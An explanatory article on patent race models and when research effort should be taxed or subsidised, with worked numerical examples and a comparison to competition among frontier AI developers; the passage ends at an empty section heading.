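# Taxes on research effort: what patent race models say and what carries over to an AI race

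## What is a patent race, and what would a tax on research effort change?

A patent race is a contest in which several firms spend money on research towards the same invention and the first to succeed wins a prize. The prize is usually a patent, the legal right to stop others from making or selling the invention for a term of years. Economists were building mathematical models of such contests by the mid-1970s, and in one that Glenn Loury published in 1979, each firm spends more on research than is good for society. If that is right, a tax on research could in principle do some good, even though governments commonly subsidise research. Some economists have since applied the same models to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), whose research may carry a risk of disaster as well as a prize.

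### The basic model

The simplest models, which Reinganum (1989) surveyed in *The Timing of Innovation*, assume that all firms are alike. They also assume that, beyond some point, each further gain in research speed costs more than the last, and that the first firm to invent gets the whole reward.

In symbols, there are n firms, and each chooses a *research intensity*, h, which measures how hard it works. A firm with intensity h pays a running cost of c(h) a year until somebody wins. Success comes at random, and h is the firm's *hazard rate*: its chance of success per unit of time, given that success has not yet come. (The name comes from the study of deaths and breakdowns. Gilbert, in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, finds "success rate" more fitting here.)

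A hazard rate of 0.05 a year gives a firm slightly less than a 5% chance of success in any one year and an average wait of 1/0.05, or 20 years. Actual waits vary widely. Half of all projects with this hazard rate would succeed within 14 years, while more than a third would still not have succeeded after 20. If the firms' chances of success are independent, their hazard rates add up. Two firms at 0.05 have a total rate, H, of 0.10, and the average wait until one of them succeeds is ten years. A firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the total, or h/H in the notation of Hunt (2001), *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*. For two equal firms, that is one half.

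In this kind of model, the hazard rate depends only on what a firm is doing now, so a firm with ten years of failed experiments is no closer to success than a newcomer with the same budget. Gilbert calls the process "memory-less". This simplifies the analysis because a firm faces the same contest at every moment until it ends, so its best research intensity never changes and a single number describes its whole plan. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* criticises such models because nobody can ever pull ahead if past research has no effect on present chances. Other models do allow for leads. Gilbert reports that in some of them a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, while in others it works harder than the leader to catch up.

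The last two quantities in the model are the *private prize*, V, which is what winning is worth to the winner, and the *discount rate*, r, which measures how much less a firm values money that arrives later. At 5% a year, $100 million due in ten years is worth about $61 million today.

A firm's expected payoff from the race, U, is then

U = (hV − c(h)) / (r + H)

The numerator is the firm's expected net gain per year during the race, which is its chance of winning that year times the prize, minus its spending. Dividing by r + H converts this yearly sum into a value today. The divisor includes H because the race ends as soon as any firm succeeds, which happens at rate H. If the sum continued for ever, the divisor would be r alone, as with a perpetual bond. A rival's effort lowers the firm's payoff by raising H.

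Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 million and discount at 5% a year. Each has an intensity of 0.05, which costs it $2 million a year. Then hV is $5 million a year, or $3 million after subtracting the cost, and each firm's payoff is $3 million/(0.05 + 0.10), or $20 million. With the same intensity and cost but no rival, a firm's payoff would be $3 million/(0.05 + 0.05), or $30 million.

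The formula comes from Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, who calculated the expected benefit and cost separately. The expected benefit is hV/(r + H), here $33.3 million, and the expected cost is c/(r + H), here $13.3 million. They also allowed for a fixed cost at the start, which only subtracts a constant. Loury had assumed that firms pay for all their research at the start, and found that a firm puts in less effort when it faces more rivals. Lee and Wilde had firms pay as they go, and this change reversed the finding, so that a firm puts in more effort when it faces more rivals.

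How hard will a firm choose to work? The easiest route to the answer is to treat a place in the race as an asset, as Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, does. The yearly return on that asset must equal the interest on its value:

rU = h(V − U) − (H − h)U − c(h)

At rate h the firm wins, gaining the prize and giving up its place in the race. At rate H − h a rival wins and the place becomes worthless. Meanwhile the firm pays its running cost. (Collecting the terms in U gives back the payoff formula.) An extra unit of h brings in V − U and costs c′(h), the marginal cost of effort, so the firm raises its intensity until

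c′(h) = V − U

Suppose that research in the invented case costs c(h) = 800h² million dollars a year. At h = 0.05, raising intensity by 0.001 costs about $80,000 more a year and adds one in a thousand to the firm's chance of winning each year. Winning would gain the firm $80 million, which is the prize minus the $20 million value of the place in the race that it gives up. The added chance is therefore also worth $80,000 a year, so the firm does not raise its intensity further.

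### Racing, colluding, and the public's interest

In the invented case, both firms choose an intensity of 0.05, and neither can raise its payoff by changing its own intensity while the other stays there. Lowering its intensity to 0.04 would reduce a firm's payoff from $20 million to $19.4 million, and raising it to 0.06 would reduce the payoff to $19.5 million. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and in a patent race it can be called a *racing equilibrium*.

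This outcome need not be the best the two firms could achieve together. If they could commit to a common plan, each would choose about 0.036 and have $21 million instead of $20 million. Those intensities are the *joint optimum*, which means they maximise the racers' combined payoff. In Doraszelski's example, which has different costs and a different prize, the gap between the firms' choices and the joint optimum is much wider. Each firm races at 0.167 and the race takes three years on average, whereas together they would choose 0.085 and take nearly six. By the measure of their combined payoff, the firms race too hard because neither counts the harm its effort does to the other's chances. This harm is called the *crowding effect*.

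The racers' interests may differ from everyone else's. The *social value* of the innovation, W, is what it is worth to everyone, including the winner, and it commonly exceeds V. Buyers of a new drug may value it at far more than they pay, and other laboratories learn from it for free. The part of the social value that the winner does not capture, W − V, is the *appropriability gap*. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median annual return was 56% to society and 25% to the innovating firm. The sample is too small and old to settle much about any industry today, but it suggests that the gap can be large.

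The *social optimum* is the set of intensities that maximises total welfare, including that of people outside the race. If the invention in the hypothetical case is worth $100 million to society, exactly what the winner gets, the social optimum and the joint optimum coincide at 0.036, and the firms race too hard. If it is worth $200 million, the social optimum rises to 0.058 for each firm, and the two firms, at the same intensities as before, research too slowly.

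### What a corrective tax does

A driver deciding whether to take her car into Manhattan at rush hour weighs her own time and fuel, but she has no reason to weigh the minutes her car adds to everyone else's journey. Since January 2025 she has also had to pay a toll to drive below 60th Street, with a base rate of $9 at peak hours. The MTA, the city's transit authority, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. According to amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*, that is about 73,000 a day, and the state reports that weekday car speeds rose by a modest 4%.

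The toll is a rough example of a *corrective tax*, a charge that makes people take into account the harm they do to others. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The IMF's *Externalities* recounts his proposal that governments charge polluters an amount equal to the harm they cause others and subsidise activities that benefit others. By that standard, the toll should equal the cost of the delay that one more car causes. But New York also wanted revenue to support $15 billion of transit investment, so the $9 shouldn't be taken as a measure of that cost.

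Research is the IMF's standard example of an activity that deserves a subsidy because it benefits others. The case for a research tax therefore depends on something that can outweigh that benefit, and in a patent race the candidate is the crowding effect.

Suppose the government charges each firm t a year for each unit of research intensity. The firm's payoff becomes

U = (h(V − t) − c(h)) / (r + H)

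and its rule for choosing h becomes c′(h) + t = V − U. The firm behaves just as it would if the prize were smaller by t. Let t be $20 million in the invented case, which comes to $200,000 a year for each percentage point of yearly hazard, or $1 million a year for a firm at 0.05. Now the extra 0.001 of intensity costs $80,000 in research and $20,000 in tax. What it brings in is about $87,000 (slightly more than before, since the tax makes a place in the race less valuable and a winner has less to give up). So the firm cuts back, as does its rival, and both settle at about 0.041. The average wait for the invention goes from ten years to a little over twelve.

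The tax lowers each firm's payoff from $20 million to $14.7 million. But the tax is a transfer, and the government can expect revenue worth $6.2 million from each firm, more than the $5.3 million each firm loses, because the two now spend less on trying to beat each other. If the winner captures the whole value of the invention, society gains from the tax. If the invention is worth $200 million to society, the loss from the two-year delay outweighs the saving on research, and total welfare falls from about $107 million to about $104 million. A subsidy would then have been the better policy. In the algebra, a subsidy is a negative t, and it raises effort for the same reason that a tax lowers it.

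### The likeness to AI development

One reason to compare AI development to a patent race is that few developers work at the frontier. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the industry as a patent race among three companies, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use two in *Racing to Ruin*.

The other is the size of the reward for leading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities gains market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman said that the firms' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect from a bid for "winner-take-most". He doubts that they will get it or that the race has a finish line.

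Some of the racers talk as though they are in a racing equilibrium but would prefer the joint optimum. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get.

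Researchers who study AI races draw on the patent race models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites Loury among its forerunners, and adds that the AI literature makes the trade-off between speed and safety more explicit. The older models leave out that trade-off. A firm that loses an ordinary patent race loses what it spent on research, but nothing that happens in its rival's laboratory can harm it further. Fudenberg and Koh add a risk of disaster that grows as the leading firm advances and that would permanently end every firm's profits. Gan's labs share the same kind of risk, and he compares their racing with a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. He notes that this rule is not a social optimum, because the joint payoff leaves out both what consumers gain from AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

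## Why do firms racing for a patent spend too much on research?

In the two-firm case above, each firm worked harder than it would have if the two had decided together. Economists first reached a similar result by asking what the best date for an invention is. They found that competition can make the invention happen too early.

### Inventing too early

Yoram Barzel made this argument in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968), and Haddock retells it in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* with farmland in place of inventions. Some farmers in the East want an empty plot in the West that has room for one farm. The resources needed to farm it earn $200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn $200 in year t, $10 more with each later year, as the population grows, and $10 less with each earlier one. The best plan is to leave the plot empty until year t and then move.

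If the land belongs to whoever occupies it first, a farmer who waits until year t will find somebody else there. A farmer who moves a year early earns $190 that year instead of $200, but gets a farm whose advantage over the East will grow every year. Another farmer would then move two years early, giving up $20 in the first year and $10 in the second, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, somebody moves ten years early, because at that date the present value of the first ten years' losses equals that of the later gains. A farmer who could safely wait would have a surplus worth $1,100 in year t, and the race eliminates all of it.

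An invention can become more valuable as its market grows. But because a patent rewards whoever comes first, firms will pay to develop an invention years before it is worth what it costs them.

The problem is easy to fix for land. A government that owns the plot can sell it, and a buyer with secure title has no reason to move before year t. Haddock notes that the United States distributed much of its interior this way. Inventions are harder because nobody can sell the rights to something nobody can yet describe. He therefore accepts a first-come, first-served rule for patents, but only with a limit on how long the right lasts.

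In Barzel's race, a farmer who moves slightly earlier than the rest is certain to win. Reinganum treats races of this kind as auctions in which a higher bid means an earlier invention, so bids would rise until winning brought no profit. In practice, an extra million dollars of research usually buys only a better chance of being first, and the models of the late 1970s focus on that chance.

### Paying at the start or along the way

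In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Loury had each firm pay for all its research at the start. Writing K(h) for the price of an intensity of h, a firm's expected payoff is

U = hV / (r + H) − K(h)

Suppose the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 5% and K(h) is 2,500h² million dollars. With two firms, each chooses an intensity of about 0.068 and pays $11.6 million. With three, each chooses 0.062 and pays $9.7 million, and with four, 0.057 and $8.2 million. Each firm pays in advance and cannot get its money back, even if a rival wins a month later. The more rivals a firm has, the less likely its last million dollars is to decide whether it wins, so it spends less. The firms' combined intensity still rises, so the average wait for the invention falls from 7.3 years with two firms to 5.4 with three and 4.4 with four.

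In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay a running cost that stops when anybody wins. In any year that the race is still on, a little more effort costs the same and adds the same chance of success that year, however many rivals there are. But extra rivals lower U, the value of staying in the race, which a firm gives up when it wins. This raises the right-hand side of the rule c′(h) = V − U, so each firm works harder.

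Real research has both up-front and running costs. A specialised laboratory is largely an up-front cost and scientists' salaries are a running cost, so theory alone doesn't settle whether a new rival will make a firm spend more or less.

The two models agree about welfare, but Lee and Wilde say that two of the four conclusions they list from Loury's paper depend on how he specified the costs. One is that each firm spends less when it has more rivals. The other is that if firms keep entering until none expects a profit, each ends up smaller than the size that gives the most speed per dollar. Loury found this for research in which a very small laboratory gets less for each dollar than a somewhat larger one. With running costs, firms in that kind of research end up larger than that size.

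The other two conclusions hold in both models. For any given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society, and if firms can enter freely, too many do. In both models, this comparison leaves out any value of the invention that the winner doesn't capture. In the up-front example with two firms, each chooses an intensity of 0.068, while the best intensity for the pair would be about 0.048.

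### The crowding effect

The reason firms overspend is easiest to see with running costs. A firm that chooses for itself follows the rule c′(h) = V − U, because winning brings it the prize and ends its own place in the race. Now let all n firms choose their intensities as a group. A win by any one of them still brings in V, but it ends the race for all of them, and their n places are together worth nU. The group's rule is therefore

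c′(h) = V − nU

The two rules differ by (n − 1)U, the size of the crowding effect, because the winner counts the loss of its own place in the race but ignores what its n − 1 rivals lose. A firm's research leaves its rivals' research as productive as before but gives them less time in which to succeed first.

For a worked case, let two firms race for a prize of $100 million, which is also what the invention is worth to society, so that V = W = 100. The discount rate is 0.05 and research costs c(h) = 500h² million dollars a year. (Research is cheaper here than in the earlier case, where the coefficient was 800.) The marginal cost is 1,000h. When both firms choose h, their total rate is 2h, and putting the payoff formula from the basic model in place of U turns the racing rule into

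1,000h = 100 − (100h − 500h²) / (0.05 + 2h)

Multiplying both sides by 0.05 + 2h and collecting terms gives

1,500h² − 50h − 5 = 0

The positive solution is h ≈ 0.077. For the joint optimum, the last term of the rule counts twice:

1,000h = 100 − 2(100h − 500h²) / (0.05 + 2h)

The same steps now give

1,000h² + 50h − 5 = 0

and the solution is exactly h = 0.05.

When they race, the firms have a combined hazard rate of 0.154 and wait 6.5 years on average for the invention. At the optimum, the rate is 0.10 and the average wait is ten years. Racing brings the invention forward by three and a half years on average and raises the firms' joint spending from $2.5 million to $5.9 million a year, though for a shorter time. In present value, getting the invention earlier is worth $8.8 million and the extra research costs $12.3 million, so the firms' combined payoff falls from $50 million to $46.5 million.

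At the optimum, each firm's place in the race is worth $25 million. A firm would gain $75 million from winning, while its marginal cost of working harder is only $50 million, so it works harder. If it subtracted the $25 million that its rival would lose, the gain would also be $50 million and it would not increase its effort. A tax on research effort is one way to make the firm account for its rival's loss.

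The loss is much smaller than in Barzel's race. Yearly spending more than doubles, but the race destroys only 7% of the surplus, partly because the extra spending brings the invention sooner. When the number of firms is fixed and costs rise steeply with effort, a race can be wasteful and still leave most of the surplus intact.

### Too many firms

If the number of firms isn't fixed, the loss can be much larger. Suppose each firm in the same example must first spend $10 million to set up a laboratory. The outcomes when one to five firms race are as follows, with payoffs in millions of dollars after the set-up cost.

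| Firms | Intensity of each | Average wait (years) | Payoff of each | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 16.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Firms keep entering as long as a newcomer can expect a profit, so four of them enter. The combined payoff would have been highest with one. (A planner who could also hold each firm to an intensity of 0.05 would choose two firms, for a combined $30 million.)

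The third firm has good reason to enter, since it expects to make $6.1 million. But its entry costs each of the first two firms $7.1 million, so the three together are $8 million worse off than the two were. Its one-in-three chance of winning comes entirely from the other two firms, whose chances each fall from a half to a third. Somebody would have made the invention anyway, so society gains only by getting it two and a half years sooner. In this example, that gain is worth less than the added expense of a third laboratory and faster spending by all the firms.

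Excessive entry is a separate problem from each firm's excessive effort. A firm already in the race ignores how its effort harms its rivals when it chooses how hard to work. A firm deciding whether to enter considers its own chance of winning but ignores how much its entry would reduce the other firms' chances. A rule that held each firm to the right level of effort might therefore still leave too many firms in the race.

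Entry into a market is usually welcome, but Haddock explains why entry into a race is different. A firm that enters a monopolist's market takes some of the monopolist's profit, but it also lowers the price, and buyers gain more than the monopolist loses. When several people race to claim a resource of fixed size, an extra contestant adds to the total cost of claiming it without creating any more of it. A patent race lies somewhere between the two cases, because an extra contestant makes the invention arrive sooner.

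Too many people may search for something valuable even when nobody is hurrying. *Excessive Productive Search* (Rasmusen 1987, unpublished draft) describes workers who give up ordinary jobs to look for a limited number of good ones. They can't search faster by trying harder, and they don't get in each other's way. Too many still search, because each worker who finds a good job leaves fewer for the others, who then have to search longer. Rasmusen suggests that the model could also describe a search for minerals or innovations.

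Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, widened the question from how many firms take part to how fast research goes, how many independent laboratories do it and how much risk they take. They conclude, more cautiously than Loury, that competition in research raises innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level", and may make research too fast and not risky enough. In their model, competition in selling existing products, by contrast, lowers innovation compared with monopoly, so it matters which kind of competition a policy affects.

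### What the result assumes

All these models of overspending assume that the loser gets nothing, but in practice losers often copy the winner. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) cites several studies that found patents give little protection in many industries, although secrecy or the large investments an imitator would need may protect an inventor instead.

If the loser gets an amount L from copying, a rival's success costs a firm only U − L, where U is the value of a place in the race. When L is larger than U, the firm gains from a rival's success. It then does too little research, because its rivals share the benefit of its effort. In the worked case without set-up costs, suppose the invention is still worth $100 million in total, but the winner and loser get $50 million each. Each firm then chooses an intensity of only 0.027, and the average wait is 18 years instead of the optimal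 ten. If the winner gets $75 million and the loser $25 million, both firms choose the optimal intensity of exactly 0.05, because a place in the race is then also worth $25 million and a firm loses nothing when its rival wins.

Doraszelski proves that, in general, two racing firms work too hard if a place in the race is worth more than the loser's reward, and not hard enough if it is worth less. In his example of costless copying, each firm chooses an intensity of 0.073, when 0.129 would be best for the two together. He writes that as copying becomes easier, a contest to get in first turns into a waiting game.

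So overspending depends on winning being worth much more than losing, but the winner need not take everything. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, defend the usual winner-takes-all assumption as an idealisation, arguing that the first firm to develop a product often takes a large share of the profits even without patents.

Dasgupta and Maskin call the assumption that firms' chances of success are independent "unsatisfactory". Much scientific knowledge is public, and rival laboratories often try the same approach to the same problem. They quote an estimate from a history of the transistor that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one as soon as they knew it was possible. The sociologist Robert Merton called such parallel discoveries "multiples". Recorded multiples probably understate the duplication, since historians rarely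 record the teams that tried and failed.

Independence matters because the models add up the firms' hazard rates. If two laboratories are doing the same experiments, the second does little to speed up discovery, and the case for having it is weaker than in the models. But parallel research need not be wasteful, because when two laboratories try different approaches, one may succeed if the other fails.

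Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competing firms choose projects that are too much alike. A simple case shows one reason. Two laboratories each have an even chance of making an invention worth $100 million, and they split the prize if both succeed. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of getting the invention is 50% and each expects $25 million. If one of them switches to an equally good independent method, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%, and each expects $37.5 million. The switch adds $25 million to their combined expected winnings, but the laboratory that switches gets only half of that, so it will stay with the common method if switching costs $15 million.

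Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that competition makes firms choose projects that are too risky, whereas Dasgupta and Stiglitz had found that firms might take too little risk. The two papers model research differently, and together they give little reason to think that racing always pushes risk in the same direction.

The last assumption is that the winner captures the whole value of the invention. Dasgupta and Maskin adopt it to isolate the effect of the winner-takes-all reward, but it is hard to defend as a description of real markets. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, illustrate a standard case in which a patent holder that charges every buyer the same price can never collect more than half of the invention's potential value, even if the patent lasts forever.

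A prize may also exceed the invention's social value. Doraszelski mentions "patent fences", clusters of patents that a firm takes out around its main invention to block substitutes and improvements. A race for such patents would be more wasteful than the race in the worked case.

Judd and colleagues add that rewarding an inventor is costly, since patents raise prices and cash prizes require taxes. If these costs were low, a planner maximizing total surplus would avoid the race by giving one firm the exclusive right at an early stage. As the costs rise, the planner does better with a smaller prize, and a race then makes firms work harder than the small prize alone would. The race also makes an inefficient firm less likely to win by luck. Some duplicated research may therefore be worth accepting, and when the prize is well below the invention's social value, even firms that ignore the crowding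 effect may do too little research.

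## When should research be taxed, and when subsidised?

The crowding effect is a reason to tax research, and the benefits that no winner captures are a reason to subsidise it. Dixit (1988), in *A General Model of R&D Competition and Policy*, included both effects in one model and called the second spillover. The right correction is a tax if the crowding effect is larger and a subsidy if the spillover is larger.

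In Dixit's model, firms can differ from one another. A firm's chance of success depends on both its initial spending, as in Loury's model, and its spending during the race, as in Lee and Wilde's. Dixit discusses Pigouvian corrections for this race, as well as policies that favour one group of colluding firms over the rest. The size of the correction is easiest to calculate when the firms are identical and have only running costs.

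### The size of the tax

Let S be the expected payoff of the whole race to society:

S = (HW − nc(h)) / (r + H)

To make S as large as possible, each firm should raise its intensity until

c′(h) = W − S

because a success brings society W but ends a race worth S. An untaxed firm follows the rule c′(h) = V − U instead. It counts V rather than W as the gain from success, which makes it work too little. It also counts U rather than S as the loss when the race ends, which makes it work too hard.

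Now charge the firm t a year for each unit of intensity. Its rule becomes

c′(h) = V − t − (U − th/(r + H))

where U is still its payoff before tax. The term th/(r + H) is the present value of the tax that the firm expects to pay before the race ends. Winning would put a stop to those payments, so the tax gives the firm a small reason to hurry as well as a large one to slow down. Setting the right-hand side equal to W − S and rearranging gives the corrective tax:

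t(1 − h/(r + H)) = (S − U) − (W − V)

All the quantities are those at the social optimum. S − U is the loss that a firm ignores when its success ends the race, and W − V is the appropriability gap. If the first is larger, t is a tax, and if the second is larger, t is a subsidy. (Research that also carried a risk of catastrophe would add further terms.)

In the worked case, two firms race for an invention worth $100 million both to the winner and to society. The discount rate r is 5%, and research at intensity h costs a firm 500h² million dollars a year. At the optimum, each firm has an intensity of 0.05, the race is worth $50 million to society and each firm's place in it is worth $25 million. Each firm therefore ignores a loss of $25 million. The tax equals this loss divided by 1 − h/(r + H), where H is the firms' combined intensity. Since h/(r + H) is 0.05/0.15, or one third, the tax is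 $37.5 million a year per unit of intensity. If the government set it at $25 million, the size of the ignored loss, each firm's intensity would fall only from 0.077 to 0.059.

This is a heavy tax. A firm at 0.05 would pay about $1.9 million a year, more than the $1.25 million it spends on research, and its payoff would fall from $23.2 million to $12.5 million. But the government would collect $25 million in present value from the two firms, so the combined total for the firms and the government would rise from $46.5 million to $50 million.

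The tax shrinks as the invention's value to society rises above the winner's $100 million. In the table below, dollar amounts are in millions and a negative tax is a subsidy.

| Social value (W) | Best intensity | Ignored loss (S − U) | Appropriability gap (W − V) | Tax (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 25 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 150 | 0.065 | 60.5 | 50 | 16.4 |
| 200 | 0.078 | 98.8 | 100 | −1.9 |
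| 300 | 0.100 | 180 | 200 | −33.3 |

The tax turns into a subsidy once W passes about $195 million, so the public must get nearly as much from the invention as the winner does before a subsidy makes sense. The threshold is that high because the ignored loss grows with the gap. If one firm does not succeed, the public will probably get the same benefits from the other somewhat later.

With more rivals, the invention would come soon anyway, so the threshold for W above which a subsidy is the better policy rises to about $295 million with three firms and nearly $400 million with four. The threshold is lower when research is slow. In the earlier case where research costs 800h², two racing firms take ten years on average instead of six and a half, and the threshold is $160 million. How W compares with V in real industries has to be measured.

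The social benefit, W, can also be smaller than the private prize, V. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, note that consumers' gains raise the social benefit relative to the private prize, while profits lost by firms outside the race lower it. If $20 million of the winner's $100 million came at the expense of such firms and buyers gained nothing beyond what they paid, W would be $80 million and the corrective tax would rise from 37.5 to 47.

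In some industries, V and W are largely unrelated. Zolnierek (1996), in *The Effects of Market Structure, Industry Conditions and Technological Opportunities*, studies an endless series of patent races in which each winner improves the product by a fixed factor and displaces the previous winner. If the factor is 1.25, the leading firm charges 25% more than its costs and keeps a fifth of its sales as profit. A rival that overtakes it charges the same price for a better product, so buyers get the whole improvement and the new leader gains only the profit that the old leader loses. Later inventors also build on the improvement without paying for it. The old leader's loss is a reason to tax research, while the gains to buyers and later inventors are reasons to subsidise it, so Zolnierek has to derive the right mixture for each version of his model.

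Firms that differ in efficiency need different tax rates. If one firm in the worked case has research costs of 1,000h², twice its rival's, the optimal research intensity is 0.055 for the efficient firm and 0.027 for the inefficient one. Achieving this takes a tax of 26 on the efficient firm and 38 on the inefficient one. The inefficient firm's rate is higher because its success would end a place in the race worth $30 million to its rival, while the efficient firm's success would end one worth $15 million. A single rate would slow the efficient firm too much or the inefficient one too little.

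### The number of firms

A tax on intensity lowers profits and so keeps some firms out. But whether it keeps out the right number is largely luck, because the tax does not make newcomers pay for the harm they do by entering.

Suppose, as before, that each firm must first spend $10 million to set up a laboratory. Without a tax, four firms enter, but the best plan has only two, each with an effort of 0.05. With a tax of 37.5, each of two firms makes $2.5 million after its set-up cost. A third firm would lose about $0.9 million, so it stays out. In this example, the tax happens to correct both effort and entry.

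If a laboratory costs only $5 million, nine firms enter without a tax. The best plan is then three firms at a research intensity of 0.043, and a tax of about 50 would hold three firms to that intensity. But each would make $1.9 million, so a fourth firm could enter and make about $0.5 million. Its entry would cost society about $0.9 million. That loss is small compared with the one the tax prevents, but the government could avoid it by charging each entrant a $1 million licence fee, which would keep out the fourth firm and still leave the other three with a profit.

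Loury's finding that free entry brings in too many firms also supports a tax. A government generally needs separate charges for research effort and entry. The entry charge should equal what a new firm costs the other firms, minus any benefit it brings the public beyond its own prize. If the appropriability gap is large enough, the government should subsidise entry instead.

The form of the tax also affects entry. A government can observe a firm's research budget more easily than its chance of success, so it might tax spending instead of intensity. In the worked case, either a 60% tax on running costs or a tax of 37.5 on intensity would hold two firms to an intensity of 0.05, but each firm would pay only $0.75 million a year under the spending tax, compared with $1.9 million under the intensity tax. With set-up costs of $10 million, the spending tax leaves enough profit for four firms to enter,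 as many as with no tax.

If the 60% tax also covered the laboratory, setting one up would cost $16 million and only two firms would enter. Including it has a second advantage in a race like Dixit's, where equipment bought at the start also raises a firm's chance of success. A tax on running costs alone would lead firms to buy more equipment and hire fewer scientists, and taxing equipment and running costs at the same rate avoids this.

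### Governments with firms of their own in the race

So far, the government has been assumed to care about every firm equally. A national government may care only about its own firms. Such a government resembles the organiser of a group of colluding firms in Dixit's model. Spencer and Brander argue in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* that each country then has a reason to subsidise, to capture a larger share of the profitable industries. When all countries subsidise, they are jointly worse off than they could be.

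Ulph and Winters (1994), in *Strategic Manpower Policy and International Trade*, explain the reasoning for a research subsidy in an industry that sells everything abroad. Before any subsidy, the home firm already does the most profitable amount of research given its rival's research, so doing slightly more costs the country almost nothing. The foreign rival responds by doing less research and producing less, which raises the home firm's selling price.

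They also recount an objection by Dixit and Grossman. If a country has a fixed number of scientists and subsidises all its high-technology industries at once, the subsidy only raises scientists' pay. By the same logic, a tax on all research would lower their pay without slowing research. If scientists can move between countries, as Ulph and Winters assume, the subsidy attracts some from abroad. In their calibrated model, it can raise national income by two and a half times the amount transferred.

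In that model, however, each firm follows its own line of research, and one firm's patent doesn't stop another from using its own discovery. Ulph and Winters find that many of the arguments reverse when the firms race for a single patent, because of how a rival responds. Grossman and Shapiro show that in a race with running costs, a firm works harder when its rival does, so a subsidy to the home firm would make the foreign firm work harder too.

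Suppose that in the worked case one of the two firms is at home and the other abroad, and that the home government cares only about its own firm's payoff before tax. The government's best policy is a tax of about 4. This slows the home firm from 0.077 to 0.074, and the foreign firm slows slightly in response. The country gains only about $20,000. If the firms instead pay for all their research at the start, as in Loury's example with costs of 2,500h², the foreign firm does less when the home firm does more. The best policy is then a small subsidy, which again gains the country about $20,000.

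Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, predict a rival's response in a race with running costs by distinguishing two incentives. The *profit incentive* is what a firm would gain by inventing if it had no rival, and the *competitive threat* is the difference between winning and losing to a rival. In the worked case, a firm with no rival would gain $100 million by winning but give up a place in the race worth $38 million, so its profit incentive is $62 million. Its competitive threat is the full $100 million, since a loser gets nothing. As its rival speeds up, the firm's gain from winning rises from $62 million towards $100 million, and it works harder.

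Copying by the loser reduces the competitive threat. In the earlier case, where the winner gets $75 million and the loser $25 million, the profit incentive and the competitive threat both equal $50 million, so a firm's best research intensity is the same whatever its rival does. If the loser gets more than $25 million, the profit incentive exceeds the threat, and a firm eases off as its rival speeds up because it would be content to copy.

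For identical firms with running costs, the strategic reason never favours a subsidy. Even in this last case, where a subsidy would slow the foreign firm, the home firm would also be content to copy and would rather its rival hurried. The strategic reason can favour a subsidy when the firms differ, for instance when losing would ruin the home firm but the foreign firm could easily imitate.

A government with several firms in the race must also consider how they affect each other. In *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* (1992, first circulated in 1989), Bagwell and Staiger study an export market in which the winner of the research contest becomes the only seller. A firm's investment changes the distribution of its production costs or, on another reading of the model, of its discovery dates. This investment is closer to Loury's up-front spending than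 to Lee and Wilde's running costs. Bagwell and Staiger find a strategic reason to subsidise research, both when it improves a firm's results on average and when it only makes them more variable. If a country has more than one firm in the contest, it also has a corrective reason to tax them. They conclude that a subsidy is likely to be attractive only when there are few domestic firms.

The corrective reason can be much stronger than the strategic one. In a version of the worked case with a third firm added, two of the three firms at home, and no set-up costs, a tax of 22 on each home firm stops them from overspending against each other. This raises their combined payoff before tax by about $1.2 million, far more than the $20,000 at stake in the strategic examples. But the foreign firm gains $2.1 million because its rivals are now slower. A government that minds its rivals' gains as well as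 its own firms' losses would hesitate over such a tax.

These conclusions depend on there being one winner. A companion paper, *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries* (Staiger and Bagwell, 1990), models several firms that keep selling after the research is done. If research makes a firm's costs more variable without lowering them on average, the strategic reason disappears and the corrective policy for a country with several firms becomes a subsidy. One plausible explanation is that a firm gains more when its competitor's costs turn out high than it loses when they turn out low, so each firm's gamble benefits the others on average.

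Where firms do research and then compete in the same market, economists more often recommend a subsidy. Leahy and Neary (1997), in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, model firms whose research lowers their own costs and, through spillovers, those of their competitors. Each firm takes into account how its research will affect its competitors' later behaviour. This strategic behaviour generally reduces research, output and welfare, which strengthens the case for subsidies, except when spillovers are low and firms respond to a competitor's expansion by cutting back. A government therefore needs to know which sort of industry it is dealing with before choosing between a tax and a subsidy.

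### Races with a leader and a follower

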